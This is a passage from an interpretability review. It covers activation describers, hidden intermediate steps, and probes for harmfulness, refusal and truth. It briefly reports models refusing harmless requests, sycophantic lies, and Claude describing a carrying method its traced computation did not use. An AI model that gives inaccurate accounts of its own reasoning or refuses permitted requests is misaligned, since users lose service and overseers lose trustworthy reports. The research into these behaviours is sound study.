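|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 98.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 96.6% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.3% | 98.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.4% | 99.0% |

A description can be mostly wrong and still useful because the reward doesn't depend on whether its claims are true. One text gave the real name of the singer Jonn Hart as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description gave "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell" instead. Each of these could still help the reconstructor by indicating that the text is about somebody's real name. When Lek and colleagues trained new systems, unsupported claims and writing errors increased as the reconstructions improved.

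They also found that the reward can ignore true information. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west, and the description correctly says "north or south". If the activation $h$ and the reconstruction $\hat h$ both have length 1, the error is

$$\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2 = 2 - 2\,h\cdot\hat h.$$

North and south cancel out, so the average of $h\cdot\hat h$ is zero for any $\hat h$ and the average error is 2, the same as it would be without the description. Lek and colleagues' alternative, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation. If the copy points roughly north-east, the reconstructor can use "north or south" to choose north, so the description earns a reward. In three models, Flow-NLA kept most of the gain in usefulness and slowed the growth of unsupported claims.

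Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, deal with invented details by having one model reconstruct the source text and a separate model answer questions about it. This recovered up to 17.1 percentage points more of the gist than the best earlier method. But the method deliberately recovers the source text, which Karvonen and colleagues had tried to rule out, so it is better suited to finding what a model has read than which concepts it uses.

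### When the nearest word is wrong

A describer that learned from human language may replace an unfamiliar concept with the closest familiar one. This seems to have happened with some of the labels in Huang and colleagues' system. When Llama was told that a user was male, the concepts they list as relevant had labels about the names "Jeff" and "Luis". The directions may well represent something broader about men, even though the labeling procedure, which looks at example texts, found only names.

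Othello-GPT shows why such an error could be hard to catch. A describer might have the words "black" and "white" but no concepts of "mine" and "yours". It could still describe every disc correctly and report whose turn it was. Every claim would be true of the game, so a check against the source would find no fault. A reconstructor could work out who owned each disc from its colour and the turn, and so rebuild the activations. The description would therefore pass both tests even though it used "black" and "white" where the model uses "mine" and "yours".

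The opposite error is also possible, because an accurate description of a thought that was not in the text would count as unsupported. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that their measure checks descriptions against the source text, not against the model's internal computation. Reconstruction is a better check on whether a description leaves something out, but it is incomplete. In their training runs, the descriptions accounted for about 75% of the variation in the activations, and the rest could include concepts that have no name.

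Researchers have tested whether describers can describe activations unlike those they trained on. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) combined activations as in a word analogy, subtracting one word's activation and adding another's. The descriptions mostly named the word that completed the analogy. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) keeps a list of candidate phrases fixed and swaps the activations to check that the ranking of the phrases changes. These tests can expose a describer that ignores the activations, but the right answer is always an existing word or phrase.

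A harder test would use a concept that has no ordinary name but has measurable effects, such as the one for answers to which Gemini assigns higher probability. Researchers could ask a describer to explain the concept, put the explanation into a prompt and check whether it changes the answers in the same way the concept does.

### Signs of a missing concept

Researchers might also detect that their list of concepts is incomplete before they know what is missing. *Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a traveller who believes the world is flat and navigates by distance to the North and South Poles. On the surface, moving closer to one pole means moving away from the other. But on a round Earth, a traveller who goes underground gets closer to both, which makes no sense without the concept of depth.

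| Pair of concepts | Relationship on a round Earth |
|---|---|
| Distance to North Pole, distance to South Pole | negative |
| Distance to North Pole, depth | negative |
| Distance to South Pole, depth | negative |

Both distances shrink as depth increases, which would suggest that they rise and fall together. On the surface they do the opposite. Parisini and colleagues call this concept frustration, after a similar conflict between magnetic particles in physics. For two known concepts, 1 and 2, and an unnamed direction $j$, it occurs when

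$$\text{sign}(Z_{12}) \neq \text{sign}(S_{1j}\,S_{2j}).$$

$Z_{12}$ is the similarity between the known concepts, and $S_{1j}$ and $S_{2j}$ are their similarities to the unnamed direction. In the example, $Z_{12}$ is negative and the product $S_{1j}S_{2j}$ is positive.

To apply this to a network, they train one model to make predictions using only the known concepts, and an SAE to supply the unnamed directions. They use a third model, which can draw on any information, to find which changes in the activations affect the prediction, and they count only those changes when measuring similarity. In 50 simulations of each world, the frustration score was higher for a round Earth than for a flat one ($p = 0.005$). Ordinary similarity, which counts all changes equally, didn't distinguish the two reliably ($p = 0.12$).

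Frustration doesn't prove that an important idea is missing. Time spent on work, sleep and leisure gives the same pattern, simply because more of one leaves less for the other two. The method can also miss a concept entirely. In the flat world of the simulations, the traveller still needed depth to find the target but had no word for it. Going deeper there didn't change the distances to the poles, so the known concepts showed no sign that one was missing.

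## Do models take the steps a task seems to need?

Researchers can use existing words to ask whether a model takes an ordinary step. For example, they can check whether a model represents a film's director when it goes from the film's title to the director's year of birth. In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) tested 18 tasks that people would naturally split into two steps like this. Each prompt gave ten solved examples and a new item, with no description of the task. In the film task, the right response to *Cape Fear* was 1942, the year its director, Martin Scorsese, was born.

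The main model tested, a three-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, could often do each of two steps separately but not both together. Depending on the task, it got the combined question wrong for 20% to 100% of the items on which it could do each step. Larger versions did better, but even the 405-billion-parameter version failed on 39% of such items in a sample of four tasks. A program that ran one step after the other would not have this problem.

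### Reading the middle layers

To see how the model reached its correct answers, Khandelwal and Pavlick used the logit lens. A transformer normally turns only its last layer's activations into words. The logit lens applies the same conversion to an earlier layer:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell))$$

This is the J-lens formula without the correction for what later layers usually do to the activations. Here $h_\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, and softmax turns the token scores into probabilities. Shone and Dunlap used the J-lens on neurons.

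At each layer, Khandelwal and Pavlick found the intermediate variable's rank in the vocabulary and divided 1 by that rank, so 1 means first place and 0.1 means tenth. One task asked for the Spanish translation of a word's antonym, so "bogus" leads to "authentic" and then "auténtico". The English antonym rose up the ranking before the Spanish answer did. In the film task, no director appeared before the year. The model's processing could differ even between tasks with the same structure, such as adding 10 to a number and doubling the result, and adding 100 and doubling the result.

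For most individual items, the intermediate variable was either clearly present or clearly absent. In 82% of items, it either ranked first or second at some layer or never entered the top ten. The figure was between 77% and 85% for four other models. The presence of the intermediate was only weakly related to success, explaining 22% of the variation in accuracy between tasks ($r^2 = 0.22$).

A better predictor was the geometry of the model's vocabulary. A language model has one list of numbers for each token it reads and another for each token it can write. For each task, Khandelwal and Pavlick looked for a single shift $t$ that would take every input to its answer:

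$$e_x + t \approx u_y$$

Here $e_x$ is the list for the input, averaged over its tokens, and $u_y$ is the list for the first token of the answer. They fitted the shift on 100 examples and tested it on the rest. The better the shift worked, the less the intermediate variable showed up ($r^2 = 0.65$). That makes sense, because finding the director is less necessary when the model can get from title to year with one fixed shift.

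I would not lean on the 0.65 too heavily, though.

The result comes from only 12 tasks, three of which involve antonyms translated into different languages. The shift could also fit well just because a task's answers resemble one another, as birth years do. The general pattern was similar with a different readout, in which the model has to repeat the word an inserted activation represents, but the correlation fell to 0.30.

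### Whether an undetected step is absent

The logit lens can miss concepts in a middle layer because it assumes they already lie along the directions they will have at the output. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) cites evidence that the lens is unreliable in early layers and fails entirely on some models. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) reports that, in the later middle layers of the language model Minerva-7B, the J-lens found hidden content on 25 prompts and the logit lens on 21.

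The variables in the film task may also be harder to detect than those in the antonym task. Khandelwal and Pavlick identified each variable by its first token, so for Scorsese the lens had to detect "Martin", a name many people share. An antonym's first token is often the whole word. The J-lens would have the same problem because, as Barez and colleagues point out, it also works mainly on single tokens.

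Gurnee and colleagues found a case where a model uses a quantity that even the J-lens doesn't show. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 passages with fixed-width lines and asked it to continue them. The model broke its lines at about the right column, so it must have kept track of their length, but no numbers appeared in the lens. Swapping the lens directions for counts in the forties with those for the sixties did not move the line breaks. When they asked the model how long a line was, numbers appeared in the lens, and the same swap changed its answer from 46 to 65. So if the lens shows no sign of a step, that is only weak evidence that the model skips it.

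Khandelwal and Pavlick tried interventions, which are better evidence. They ran the model on a word in the German version of the antonym task, copied the activation where the antonym was clearest, and inserted it into a run on another word in the Spanish version. If the model uses the antonym, its answer should move towards the Spanish translation of the copied antonym. It moved only a little. That translation's score rose by 0.20 while the original answer's fell by 0.95, so the swap disrupted the model more than it redirected it. In the arithmetic tasks, the copied activation seemed to carry the final answer of the run it came from, not the intermediate result.

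The effects were generally weaker in runs that had shown no intermediate of their own, which fits the idea that those runs took a more direct route. But the test couldn't be run on the film task, because it needs a second task with the same first step and a different second step. The only evidence that the director is missing in the film task is therefore that two readouts failed to find it.

### Texas and a shortcut at the same time

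A model can also use both an intermediate step and a shortcut around it on the same question. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". They built a stand-in for the model from a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million latents and traced which latents affected which. Latents for Dallas activated latents for Texas, which combined with latents for "capital" to produce "Austin". There was also a shortcut from Dallas to Austin that did not go through Texas.

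The researchers checked the path through Texas in the real model. Suppressing the Dallas latents weakened the Texas latents but had little effect on those for naming a capital. When the researchers replaced the Texas latents with California ones, taken from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". Some replacements that weren't US states had to be applied more strongly to change the answer.

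So the 82% of items that Khandelwal and Pavlick could classify may not divide neatly. Their classification measures how visible the intermediate was, and an item with a visible intermediate could also have a shortcut. The Dallas example shows that both routes can coexist but not how often they do, because Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying results on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published were successes.

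Gurnee and colleagues also tested the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appeared in the J-lens, although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts of this kind, similar swaps produced the predicted answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

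The model seems to use the animal before it has the number, because swapping the intermediate took effect about 17 percent earlier than swapping the answer. If the "spider" direction already contained some "8", swapping it would change the answer directly, and both swaps should take effect at the same depth.

They also built representations of the intermediates without the lens and split each into a part the lens could read and a remainder. The readable part made up only 10–15% of the variance, but swapping it gave the predicted answer on 61% of 90 prompts, while swapping the remainder did so on 28%. For this sort of question, the lens seems to capture most of what affects the answer, unlike in the line-length case.

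The prompts may explain part of the difference from the film task. "The animal that spins webs" spells out the first step, whereas Khandelwal and Pavlick left out such wording to avoid encouraging two-step processing. But leaving it out doesn't always prevent the step. In *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025), Gemma-2-27B was given pairs such as "Lausanne, Bern" and had to give a capital for a new place. A small set of attention heads computed the country, which the prompt never named.

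The steps a model takes can also change during training. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) followed a model as it learned two-step questions. While the model was memorising, the final answer became visible before the middle entity had clearly formed, but once the model could generalise, the middle entity came first.

However, the order in which results become visible doesn't settle whether a model skipped a step. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) proposes that a model recalls facts for several steps as context builds up across layers and tokens, then extracts the answer from them, rather than finishing one step before starting the next. If so, a later fact could become visible before an earlier one even if the model skipped nothing. The same difficulty applies to Othello-GPT, which late in the game often has the legal moves before it has the full board.

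### Adding on a circle

Small networks trained on arithmetic are easier to analyze. To add 9 and 5 on a twelve-hour clock, a person might get 14 and then subtract 12. A network can get the answer without either step.

Place each number $a$ from 0 to $n-1$ at the angle $\theta_a = 2\pi a/n$ on a circle, and let the network store the cosine and sine of that angle. School trigonometry gives the position of the sum:

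$$\cos(\theta_a+\theta_b) = \cos\theta_a\cos\theta_b - \sin\theta_a\sin\theta_b$$

$$\sin(\theta_a+\theta_b) = \sin\theta_a\cos\theta_b + \cos\theta_a\sin\theta_b$$

The network then scores each possible answer $c$ by how closely its position matches:

$$\text{score}(c) = \cos(\theta_a+\theta_b)\cos\theta_c + \sin(\theta_a+\theta_b)\sin\theta_c = \cos(\theta_a+\theta_b-\theta_c)$$

This reaches its maximum of 1 only when $c$ is the wrapped sum.

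With $n = 12$, each number is 30° further round than the last, so 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. The cosine of the angles' sum is $0 \times (-0.87) - (-1) \times 0.5 = 0.5$, and the sine is $(-1) \times (-0.87) + 0 \times 0.5 = 0.87$. These values give the point at 60°, which represents 2. The calculation never produces 14 or subtracts 12, because 420° and 60° are the same angle.

The correct answer scores 1 here, only slightly more than its neighbours, 1 and 3, which score 0.87. Adding a second circle, which each number goes round five times as fast, widens the gap. The neighbours score −0.87 on that circle and 0 in total, while the correct answer totals 2 and no wrong answer totals more than 1. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) reports that the first study to work out this mechanism found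 three to eight such frequencies in each transformer.

The calculation above is the Clock algorithm. It has to multiply quantities that depend on $a$ by quantities that depend on $b$, which is awkward for a network that mostly adds. The Pizza algorithm starts by averaging the two positions instead:

$$\tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}\cos\theta_a+\cos\theta_b\\ \sin\theta_a+\sin\theta_b\end{pmatrix} = \cos\tfrac{\theta_a-\theta_b}{2}\begin{pmatrix}\cos\tfrac{\theta_a+\theta_b}{2}\\ \sin\tfrac{\theta_a+\theta_b}{2}\end{pmatrix}$$

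For 9 and 5, the midpoint is (−0.43, −0.25), which lies at 210°. Doubling that angle gives 420°, which is equivalent to 60° and again represents 2. For opposite numbers such as 9 and 3, the midpoint is the centre, which has no angle, so the network needs its other circles.

Later work has undermined Zhong and colleagues' conclusion that networks learn both algorithms. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined hundreds of trained networks, as well as a "clock" and a "pizza" network that Zhong and colleagues had released. In both released networks, the first layer of neurons had the flat disc of summed positions expected from the Pizza algorithm, and two dimensions captured over 99% of the variation. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the pure Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise in practice.

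Their explanation starts from single neurons. Before its nonlinear step, each neuron adds a wave that depends on $a$ to a wave that depends on $b$:

$$\cos(\theta_a+\phi) + \cos(\theta_b+\phi')$$

The order of the two numbers doesn't affect the sum, and in these networks the offsets $\phi$ and $\phi'$ were nearly always equal, which produces the disc. Networks that receive the two numbers in separate slots learn unrelated offsets and a doughnut-shaped arrangement. The disc is a flattened version of the doughnut, so Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues group the two in one family.

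McCracken and colleagues describe the shared method more abstractly, as an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. The exact version finds 9 + 5 on the dial from remainders. Dividing the sum by 3 leaves 2, so the answer is 2, 5, 8 or 11. Dividing it by 4 also leaves 2, so the answer is 2, 6 or 10. Only 2 is on both lists. In a trained network, each neuron responds to a looser group of answers, and the groups overlap at the right answer. The approximate version works even when $n$ is prime and has no smaller divisors, and the number of frequencies it needs grows only with the logarithm of $n$.

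Whether all these networks run "the same algorithm" depends on how detailed the description is. The circle itself is better established. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) cites seven studies that found it. None of the later accounts includes the 14.

### Three accounts of combining shuffles

Researchers had more trouble with permutations. The task is to combine two shuffles of five cards into the single shuffle that has the same effect. There are 120 shuffles, which make 14,400 pairs. In the version in *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026), the network trains on 40% of the pairs and is tested on the other 8,640, which are new combinations of familiar shuffles. It can therefore pass the test only by learning how shuffles combine. A person would probably follow one card at a time through both shuffles.

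In *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), Chughtai, Chan and Nanda argued that the network turns shuffles into matrices. Mathematicians call this a representation of the group: it gives each shuffle $a$ a matrix $\rho(a)$ such that

$$\rho(a)\rho(b) = \rho(ab).$$

Multiplying the matrices then combines the shuffles. To score an answer $c$, the network would compute the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of $\rho(ab)\rho(c^{-1})$, where $c^{-1}$ undoes $c$. With the most obvious choice of matrices, the trace is the number of cards that $ab$ and $c$ send to the same place, so it is highest when the two shuffles are identical. The idea extends the Clock, which combines rotations instead of shuffles.

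Their own results gave some reason to doubt this account. In one network trained on five objects, the matrices explained about 90% of the variation in the hidden layer, but $\rho(ab)$, the intermediate variable the account depends on, explained only about 12%.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the setup in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and found no sign of matrix multiplication, except in the trivial case where each matrix is a single number that marks a shuffle as odd or even. They found neurons that respond to cosets, which here are sets of shuffles with something in common, such as putting card A on top.

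A neuron can check whether two shuffles put a given card in a given place without following every card. Suppose the first shuffle moves card A to some place, and the second moves the card in some place to the top. Card A ends up on top exactly when the two places are the same. Let the neuron receive 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 from the first shuffle, depending on where A goes, and the negative of the corresponding number from the second. If the places match, the total is zero. If A goes to second place and the second shuffle moves the fifth card to the top, the total is 2 + 4 = 6, so the neuron fires, which shows that A is not on top. The neuron's nonlinear step removes negative totals, so another neuron with reversed signs has to detect them. With five cards and five places, 25 such checks identify any shuffle.

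If this account is right and the network depends only on whether a total is zero, replacing the nonlinear step with one that turns negative numbers positive should help. The replacement reduced average loss over 128 networks from about two millionths to less than one trillionth. Reversing the signs on one side reduced accuracy to zero, while reversing them on both sides did no harm.

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found both accounts incomplete. The matrix account doesn't explain how the network does the multiplication, and the coset account doesn't determine which values the neurons should take. Each is right about individual neurons, but neither explains how the neurons combine to give an answer. Wu and colleagues found small sets of vectors that the matrices only rearrange. With four cards, for example, the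 vectors can point to the corners of a tetrahedron, and each shuffle rearranges the corners. Neurons built from pairs of these vectors have both the matrix structure and the coset structure.

Their account also explains a previously unexplained result from 2023, that networks learned one set of four-dimensional matrices much more often than another of the same size. The more common set needs at least 25 neurons, while the rarer one needs at least 100.

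Wu and colleagues tested each explanation by using it to prove a minimum accuracy for the network. A program builds an idealised network from the explanation, calculates how far the real one could differ from it, and counts the inputs on which the difference is too small to change the answer. Across 100 networks, the coset explanation never guaranteed an accuracy above 0%. The new explanation guaranteed at least 95% for 45 of them, in about a third of the time needed to try every input. It guaranteed nothing for most of the others, many of which turned out not to fit it. Wu and colleagues say they understand roughly half the networks. A failed proof doesn't show that an explanation is wrong, because the bounds may be looser than necessary.

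They also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that could not have been using the steps in the coset account. The results pointed in the same direction as the original ones, which had seemed to support that account.

### Carrying the one

Children learn to add 36 and 59 by adding 6 and 9 to get 15, writing 5, carrying 1, and then adding the tens. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku instead uses two parallel routes. One estimates the total from latents such as "something near 36 plus something near 60", which lead to "near 92". The other works out only the last digit, 5, using a latent for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9". Together they give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

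This method doesn't require carrying. If the estimate is less than five away from the true total, knowing the last digit is enough to find the exact answer. That may be why Sutter and colleagues had trouble finding a convincing "carry" variable in Llama, although Llama is a different model and may add differently.

When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude how it had got 95, it described the method taught in school, including "carried the 1". They traced the calculation on that longer prompt and found the same routes as before. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and to add by a separate process. Its description therefore shows how people say they add. The traced routes are simplified, so the parts they leave out could in principle include a carrying step, but the model's description is not evidence of one.

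The last-digit latent also works outside arithmetic exercises. It was active when the model had to predict the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The latents indicated a journal founded around 1960. Volume 1 came out the year after a year ending in 9, and 6 + 9 ends in 5, so the year of volume 36 had to end in 5. Swapping the latent for one that adds 9 and 9 changed the prediction from 1995 to 1998. This is good evidence that the last digit is an intermediate variable in the model, though the carried 1 doesn't seem to be.

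A model can carry out the operations in a calculation in the same order a person would. Given (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, Claude Opus 4.5 showed 21, then 42, then 49 in the J-lens at successively later layers, and Gurnee and colleagues confirmed the order by patching activations. In these examples, the model seems to follow the human steps from one operation to the next, but not within a single addition.

Researchers have two general accounts of how models do that addition. In the "bag of heuristics" account, a model uses many rules of thumb rather than a single method, and each rule responds to a pattern in the inputs by making certain answers more likely. The trigonometric account is closer to the circles in small networks. A research digest from IAIFI, an institute for AI and physics, reports that language models represent numbers along a helix, which researchers found in three models of different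 design. One of them, GPT-J, gets 80.5% of two-digit additions right.

The accounts overlap. If one turn of the helix covers ten numbers, the position around the circle gives the last digit and the height gives the rough size, which are the two quantities Claude's routes track. A latent for "ends in 6" could detect one part of the circle. The heuristics might describe how a model combines the numbers it stores as a helix.

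The two accounts disagree about how the model combines the digits. If a model adds angles, one mechanism should handle every pair of last digits. Claude's latent for 6 and 9 looks more like an entry in a memorised table, which favours the heuristics account, at least in that model. But someone who examined a modular addition network one neuron at a time might also think that each neuron had its own rule. Switching parts off would help distinguish the two accounts. Removing the table entry for 6 and 9 should cause errors only when adding numbers that end in those digits, while damaging a shared circular representation should cause errors across many pairs.

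### How to settle whether a step is present

For *Cape Fear*, researchers could ask the model who directed various films, find where it represents each answer, and swap in another director during the birth-year question. As with George Eliot and *Middlemarch*, the swap should change the model's answers about both birth year and birthplace. It should also take effect at an earlier layer than swapping the year itself. If all of this happened, it would be hard to explain unless the model was using a representation of the director to reach its answers.

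Failing this test would not prove that the step is absent, since the model could represent the director differently in the two questions. To get positive evidence of a direct route, researchers could also train the model to believe that someone else directed *Cape Fear* and check that the new belief holds up across differently worded questions. If the model still answered 1942, it would probably be going straight from the title to the year.

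Researchers can test this ability more cleanly with a made-up film. If the model learns the film's director from one text and the director's year of birth from another, no text connects the title to the year, so the model can't answer from a memorised shortcut. A correct answer would show that the model can take both steps, but not that it does so for films it already knows.

A proof like the one Wu and colleagues built can show that a very small network doesn't need a given step to get its answers, by guaranteeing the network's accuracy from an account that leaves the step out. For a language model with several routes to an answer, measuring how much it relies on one route may be more useful than a yes-or-no answer. Suppressing every trace of Texas and checking how much of the model's preference for "Austin" remains would give a rough idea of how much it relies on the shortcut.

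## Do safety labels match the distinctions models make?

Developers train probes on labels such as "harmful" and treat the output as the model's own classification of a request. The model may split or merge the developers' categories, or draw the boundaries between them differently. Because developers rely on the probes in this way, a mismatch matters more here than in addition, where it makes little difference to users whether a model carries the 1 as long as the sum is right.

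### Harmful requests and refused requests

When researchers found a direction that pushes a model towards refusing requests, they often assumed it also represented harmfulness, and some used it to predict which requests were harmful. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, so for a well-behaved model the labels "harmful" and "refused" apply to the same requests. Researchers therefore can't tell from a probe trained on that model's ordinary behaviour whether it detects harmfulness or refusal.

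Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, avoided this problem by studying mistakes, where models refuse harmless requests or answer harmful ones. They recorded activations when models correctly refused harmful requests and when they correctly accepted harmless ones, and found the centre of each group. Then they checked which centre the activations for the mistakes were closer to. They did this at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after a few formatting tokens that mark the end of the user's turn.

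| Mistake | Closer group at the end of the request | Closer group at the end of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request, accepted | refused harmful | accepted harmless |
| Harmless request, refused | accepted harmless | refused harmful |

The activations group by harmfulness at the end of the request, but a few tokens later they group by whether the model is about to refuse. The model therefore seems to refuse some requests that it has internally classified as harmless. However, the later grouping could still reflect harmfulness if the model had by then misclassified these requests as harmful and refused them for that reason.

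To settle this, Zhao and colleagues intervened on the model's activations. They took the difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless requests at the earlier token as a harmfulness direction, and used the later token for a refusal direction. Adding either direction to the activations makes a model refuse harmless requests, so counting refusals can't distinguish them. The reply-inversion test therefore uses a task in which a judgement of harm and a refusal call for opposite words. The prompt states that a user wants to make a cake, asks whether this could cause harm, and tells the model to reply "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise.

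In the cake example, the unmodified model replies "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changes the reply to "Certainly", meaning that the request is harmful, while adding the refusal direction leaves it at "No". This example is not decisive by itself, because a direction that favours negative words would produce "No" whether or not it represented harm. The example of a user who wants to make a bomb is stronger evidence, because the unmodified model replies "Certainly" and adding the refusal direction changes the reply to "No". A direction that represented harm should have made "Certainly" more likely.

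This also raises doubt about the word "refusal", because a model that answers the question with an ordinary "No" has not declined to do anything. The refusal direction may partly represent negative-sounding replies, in which case "refusal" is another human label that fits only roughly.

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, September 2026) followed this up with four open models. In GPT-OSS-20B, the harmfulness and refusal directions had a cosine similarity of 0.16, which puts them about 81 degrees apart. Zhao and colleagues had found about 0.1 in Llama 2. But when Reblitz-Richardson built both directions at the last token of the request, the similarity was 0.977. The two directions came from overlapping sets of examples at that token, so they were bound to be similar. The 0.16 figure is also flawed because it compares directions from different tokens, where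 a model may arrange its activations differently. Building both directions at one token, from sets that include many of the model's mistakes, would be a fairer comparison.

The causal evidence also weakened in the follow-up. Adding the harmfulness direction flipped 33% of replies in Qwen2.5-14B, a larger relative of one of the four models. In Llama-3.1-8B, it initially flipped 23%, but it flipped none under a stricter control that matched the strength of the intervention and compared it with random directions. Under that control, it moved replies slightly towards "safe". The follow-up therefore supports the reply-inversion result only in Qwen2.5-14B.

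Reblitz-Richardson also tested whether refusal depends on a model's wider moral distinctions, by swapping OLMo-3-7B's activations between the two requests in each of 42 matched pairs. Each swap changed the activations only along a few directions that separate moral from neutral content. The table shows how much of a full swap's effect each restricted swap reproduced.

| Moral directions swapped | Effect on moral judgement | Effect on refusal |
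|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 16 | 0.66 | 0.24 |

In OLMo, swapping more of these moral directions keeps increasing the effect on moral judgement, but the effect on refusal levels off after three, near the 0.33 that comes from swapping a single harm direction. OLMo therefore appears to refuse based on something narrower than "wrong". With only 42 pairs, though, a 95% interval for the difference between the two effects includes zero. Llama doesn't show this pattern. In a comparable layer, swapping the moral directions reproduced 0.85 of the effect on refusal and 0.79 of the effect on judgement, so two chatbots that refuse the same request may do so on different grounds.

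Harmfulness and refusal may each divide further. Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions vary by type of risk, while refusal directions are more consistent. But *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies 11 refusal directions. It sorts the refusals they produce into five types, such as "I am not able to do that", and finds that the most common type depends on the direction.

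So the models distinguish two things that earlier researchers treated as one. The evidence for this distinction is fairly good, since the analysis of mistakes doesn't depend on steering and *HARC* (2026) also reports separable directions. It is much less certain how far apart the two are, and whether the harmfulness direction controls judgement in every model.

### True, false and "not"

Early truth probes came from simple statements such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Spain". They worked on new statements of the same kind but could fail on "Paris is not in Spain". Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, in *Truth is Universal*, explained the failure in 2024 by finding that truth takes up two directions in a model's activations. Let $\tau$ be $+1$ for a true statement and $-1$ for a false one, and let $p$ be $+1$ for an ordinary statement and $-1$ for one that contains "not". The activations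 are then roughly

$$a \approx \mu + \tau\,t_G + \tau p\,t_P,$$

where $\mu$ is an average for the topic, $t_G$ is a general truth direction and $t_P$ is a second direction whose sign depends on the negation.

| Statement | $\tau$ | $p$ | $\tau p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Paris is in Spain | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Paris is not in Spain | +1 | −1 | −1 |

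A probe trained only on the first two rows can't tell $t_G$ from $t_P$, because $\tau$ and $\tau p$ are equal there, so it learns their sum. If the two directions are perpendicular, its score for any statement, measured from the topic's average, is

$$(t_G + t_P)\cdot(\tau\,t_G + \tau p\,t_P) = \tau\left(\lVert t_G\rVert^2 + p\,\lVert t_P\rVert^2\right).$$

For a negated statement, the two terms in the brackets have opposite signs. If $t_P$ is the longer direction, the probe labels every true negated statement false and every false one true.

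The last column of the table is $+1$ whenever the statement mentions Paris and France, and $-1$ whenever it mentions Paris and Spain. The second direction might therefore record that Paris and France belong together, regardless of what the statement says about them. If so, the researchers' label mixed two quantities that the model represents separately, as with disc colour in Othello-GPT.

Bürger and colleagues trained a probe that allows for both directions. It was 94% accurate on simple statements and 95% accurate on more realistic scenarios in which the model itself produced the lies. An ordinary linear probe scored 79% on those scenarios. These results are good evidence that $t_G$ tracks something close to truth, although $t_G$ might itself be a combination of simpler directions.

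Later work gives some support to the idea of a general truth direction. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that probes trained on simple statements in Llama-3.1-8B also worked on statements joined by "and" or "or", though less well on those with "or". A probe's high score needs to be checked against what the text alone would predict, as Garg does for published truth probes. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) proposes that models have both general truth directions and ones specific to a subject or type of statement, which would explain why some probes transfer well and others fail badly.

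The specific directions were better at changing the model's behaviour. One explanation in the paper is that only they affect the output, and that a probe can build a "general" direction by adding them up. If so, a probe could easily detect general truth even though the model doesn't use it. The paper also reports that post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, moves sycophantic lies (false statements that flatter or agree with the user) further from other falsehoods in the model's activations. The way a model groups falsehoods can therefore change during training.

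### Statements that are neither true nor false

"The city of Staakess is located in Marbate" is neither true nor false to a model, because both places are invented. A probe with only those two labels must still assign it one. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) tested probes in 16 open models on statements like this about cities, medicines and word meanings. The usual probes often classified the invented statements as true or false with high confidence, even with an added procedure that allowed them to abstain.

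Their own method trains three probes, one each for "true", "false" and "neither", and examines every token in the sentence instead of only the last. It classified statements more accurately and carried over better to new subjects. They also found that the "true" and "false" directions were not exact opposites, which they take as evidence that models don't place truth and falsehood at two ends of one line.

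Part of that result follows from having three groups. If the groups sit at the corners of an equilateral triangle, the directions that pick out "true" and "false" are 120 degrees apart rather than 180, because each probe must also exclude "neither". But the triangle is still evidence that the model does not represent an unknown claim as halfway between true and false. If it did, the "neither" statements would lie on the line between the other two groups, and no linear probe could pick them out.

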